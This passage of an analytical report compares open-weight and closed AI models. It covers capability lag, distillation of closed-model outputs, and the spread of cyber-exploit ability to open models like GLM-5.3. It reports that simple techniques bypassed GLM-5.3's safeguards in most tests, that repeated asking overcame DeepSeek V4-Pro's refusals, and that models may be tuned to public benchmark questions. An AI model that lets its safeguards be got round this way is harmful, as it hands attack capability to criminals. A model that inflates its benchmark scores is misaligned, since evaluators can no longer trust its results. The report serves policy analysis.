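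For now, price seems to attract more customers to open models than access restrictions do. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the head of the software company Kong said use of open models had surged because the leading closed ones were "too expensive". Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, said cheaper models were good enough for many routine tasks and could cost up to 50 times less.

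Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter in August had open weights. OpenRouter is an aggregator, so this figure leaves out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Developers who used open models were less likely to have put them into finished products, which Mozilla, an advocate of open AI, attributes to poor tools.

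### How far open-weight models lag

The open-weight lag is how long open-weight models take to match a closed model's level of ability. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months on its capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score. In May 2026, it estimated a lag of four months for models released since January. The gap on the index was eight points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

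*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest general estimate, using a different index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It measures how long after the first publicly available closed model reached at least the same score an open model's weights came out. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that model's score. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, matched Claude Fable 5 after 175 days.

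Government testers and Epoch AI have also measured narrower abilities. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared Z.AI's GLM-5.2 (June 2026) with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability and with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a similar gap in cybersecurity, down from a gap of 6–10 months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch AI's result for the newer GLM-5.3 in October.

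| Date of estimate or model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| June 2026 (GLM-5.2) | General | About 6 months |
| June 2026 (GLM-5.2) | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 (GLM-5.3) | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| November 2026 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | General | 64 days at release |
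| December 2026 (Ergo) | General | 175 days at release |

Measuring the lag on the day of release understates how far open models trail, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had reached 93 days. If no open model improves on it for three months after its release, the lag will reach about 155 days and average about 110 over that period.

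The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public questions, deliberately or by accident, more easily than to questions they haven't seen. A company's own comparisons can also be flattering, as with Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 in July. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Raschka's index still put K3 95 days behind at release.

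Even a good index can't measure precisely how far a single open-weight model lags behind closed ones. Epoch AI's best estimate for Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, was 151.6. That placed it between GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, both released five months earlier, but the margin of error ran from 148.4 to 159.3. The low end was below the score of GPT-5, released the previous August, and the high end was above that of GPT-5.5, released three days after K2.6. Some of the error probably affects all the models alike, so the lag is less uncertain than this range suggests.

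Gaps in points can change quickly. Mozilla reports a five-point gap on Epoch AI's index on 1 September. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A month later its successor, Fable 5.2, set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That single release added eight points, as many as the average gap in May.

Mozilla also estimated the lag from the length of task that models can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Open models reached a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. The maximum length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models, so they could handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open models could. The maximum for open models doubled faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but Mozilla calls its calculation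 simplified, and one new closed model could upset the projection.

Providers tightened access throughout this period by withdrawing logprobs, hiding reasoning, checking customers' ownership and closing thousands of accounts. The average general lag still stayed at around three or four months, which suggests that the restrictions did not greatly slow open-weight developers. They may have had some effect, because the lag might have shrunk without them. Chinese developers also often evaded them.

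### How much progress comes from distillation

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI treated distillation as the core of Chinese AI development. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thinks it helps but doubts that it is crucial. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude too few to matter much, but thinks the far larger campaigns by MiniMax and Moonshot could have meaningfully improved their models. He expects the effect to be hard to measure in months.

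Lambert sees distillation largely as a way around a shortage of chips. A developer that can't buy enough chips can use an American company's computers to generate its training data, and getting a forbidden account is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. If this view is right, distillation would be less useful to a developer that could buy more chips.

Reinforcement learning is the strongest reason to doubt that Chinese progress would stop without outputs from American models. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to reason without solutions from a teacher model, and a developer that starts from copied answers still has to create varied problems, grade attempts reliably and stop the model from cheating the grader. A developer without a teacher model could start from its own model's correct answers or pay Chinese experts to write solutions, though both would probably cost more than copying.

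Epoch AI's essay comes closest to quantifying distillation's contribution. According to the essay, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Smaller developers could try to compensate by inventing better methods or copying published ones, but large companies can do the same. Distillation gives more help to developers that are behind, because the leading company has no stronger model to copy.

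The essay gathers several pieces of evidence on how much computing a student can save:

- Distilling R1 into Qwen models saved several times the pretraining on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and over a hundred times on MATH.
- Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its method, so this is an upper limit on what distillation contributed.
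- People preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini model did much worse on some tests.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes from this that distillation can reduce the computing needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Small student models also lose much of the benefit. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on the AIME mathematics competition, while a student with 32 billion weights solved 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9%.

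A rough calculation can convert such a saving into time. If the effective computing power behind the best models, counting better methods as well as more chips, grows tenfold a year, a developer that needs only a third as much to match a given model saves log 3 / log 10 = 0.48 years, or nearly six months. Losing all access to teacher models could then lengthen a four-month lag to about ten months. That estimate is probably too high, because the developer would find other data. But it suggests that distillation could save Chinese developers several months, even if they could manage without it.

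A large controlled experiment would help settle the matter. A developer could train two versions of the same base model, one with a teacher model's outputs and one without, and then give both the same reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues did something similar with small student models in mathematics and found that teacher outputs still helped after the reinforcement learning. Nobody has published such a test for large coding agents, the area where Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated their copying.

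Cutting developers off could also provide evidence of whether distillation is central. If it is, a company that loses access to Claude should soon fall behind in the skills it had been copying, but much less in others. Researchers would need to know when the company actually lost access, which is difficult while transfer stations keep selling access. Training records would be better evidence because they would show which outputs a developer used and how much each set improved the model.

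American providers refuse many cybersecurity requests, so results in that field offer a weak test of whether withholding answers slows copying. GLM-5.3 lags the frontier there by 6 to 7 months, longer than most recent estimates for general ability, as expected if withholding works. But CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which was closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall. The estimates also use different tests and models, so the comparison can't settle the dispute.

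### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Any restriction on a closed model can keep an ability from attackers only until open-weight models catch up. For example, Anthropic put unusually tight restrictions on the ability to build complete cyberattacks without human help, but an open-weight developer matched that ability within months.

| Date (2026) | Release | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 vetted organisations |
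| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | Paying subscribers, and API customers a day later, with safeguards |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | Everyone, with safeguards |
| August | GLM-5.3 | Anyone with suitable hardware |

In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights four to five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In an Anthropic report, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete exploits without help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

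Anthropic competes with Z.AI, but Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion about the model's abilities. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the model produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers can no longer assume that users will receive a fix before attackers understand it.

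Z.AI could have learned little from Mythos Preview's outputs, because so few organisations had access. But it could have learned from other models, including GPT-5.5, from which the American agencies say it copied billions of tokens. The UK institute counted both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview among the largest advances in cyber ability it had seen. So restricting the most dangerous model did not keep every useful output from Z.AI, which may also have developed much of the ability itself.

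If an open-weight model will provide the same ability anyway, the time a restriction can protect is roughly:

protected time = the shorter of the restriction and the open-weight lag

OpenAI delayed GPT-5.5's API by one day, which could provide only one day of protection. Anthropic kept models of Mythos Preview's class from the public for 63 days, until it released Fable 5 with safeguards. If it had kept them restricted for a year, the restriction would have been the main barrier for only four or five months, until GLM-5.3 appeared. After that, it would mostly have inconvenienced honest users who preferred Claude.

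Access controls on a closed model can still help after a comparable open model is released, because some attackers can't run a large open model or won't think to, and the closed model may still be better at the task. Providers also restrict each new model, so attackers who rely on open weights remain several months behind. That delay helps defenders if they find and fix flaws quickly enough.

Restrictions can also lengthen the lag. If withholding outputs made open-weight developers take seven months instead of five to match an ability, defenders would gain two months for every new ability, including those the provider released with safeguards. The dispute over distillation therefore matters for security, because lasting limits on copying might provide considerable protection if they worked.

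### The benefits of open weights and the loss of monitoring

People also use open-weight models for things that no closed provider offers. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. In East Africa, farmers can diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Chat products and APIs need a connection, and their providers can withdraw them at any time.

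AISI lists similar advantages, including private hosting and a model that nobody else can change or retire. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. Open models can also be far cheaper. A long simulated attack on a company's network cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The savings help criminals as much as they help small security teams test their own defences.

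The developer of an open model gives up monitoring, suspensions and almost every other safeguard discussed so far. Training the model to refuse still has some effect, but anyone with the weights can usually undo it with more training. When V4-Pro refused a cybersecurity task, the institute could often get it to comply without retraining it, by asking again a few times.

Open models have also helped defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. A critic named Papadatos called this overstated, because a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its methods in a week. Repairs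 under Project Glasswing have been slow, which supports Papadatos's view, at least where flaws are easier to find than to fix.

The balance therefore depends on what the model can do. Openly releasing a crop-disease model helps farmers a great deal, and losing the means to monitor it does almost no harm. For a model that can build attacks on a browser used by 200 million people, that loss is serious and permanent. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks reportedly covers certain closed models but no open ones so far, even though a closed provider can still withdraw its model after a bad result.

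Open-weight developers could borrow from closed providers by delaying the release of their weights. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to release the weights at the end of the month, so outsiders had about two weeks to test the model while Moonshot could still withhold them. A longer gap would give government testers time to look for dangerous abilities and software companies time to prepare. It would also make the developer less appealing to customers who want to run the model themselves, so a company competing with other open-weight developers would be reluctant to wait alone.
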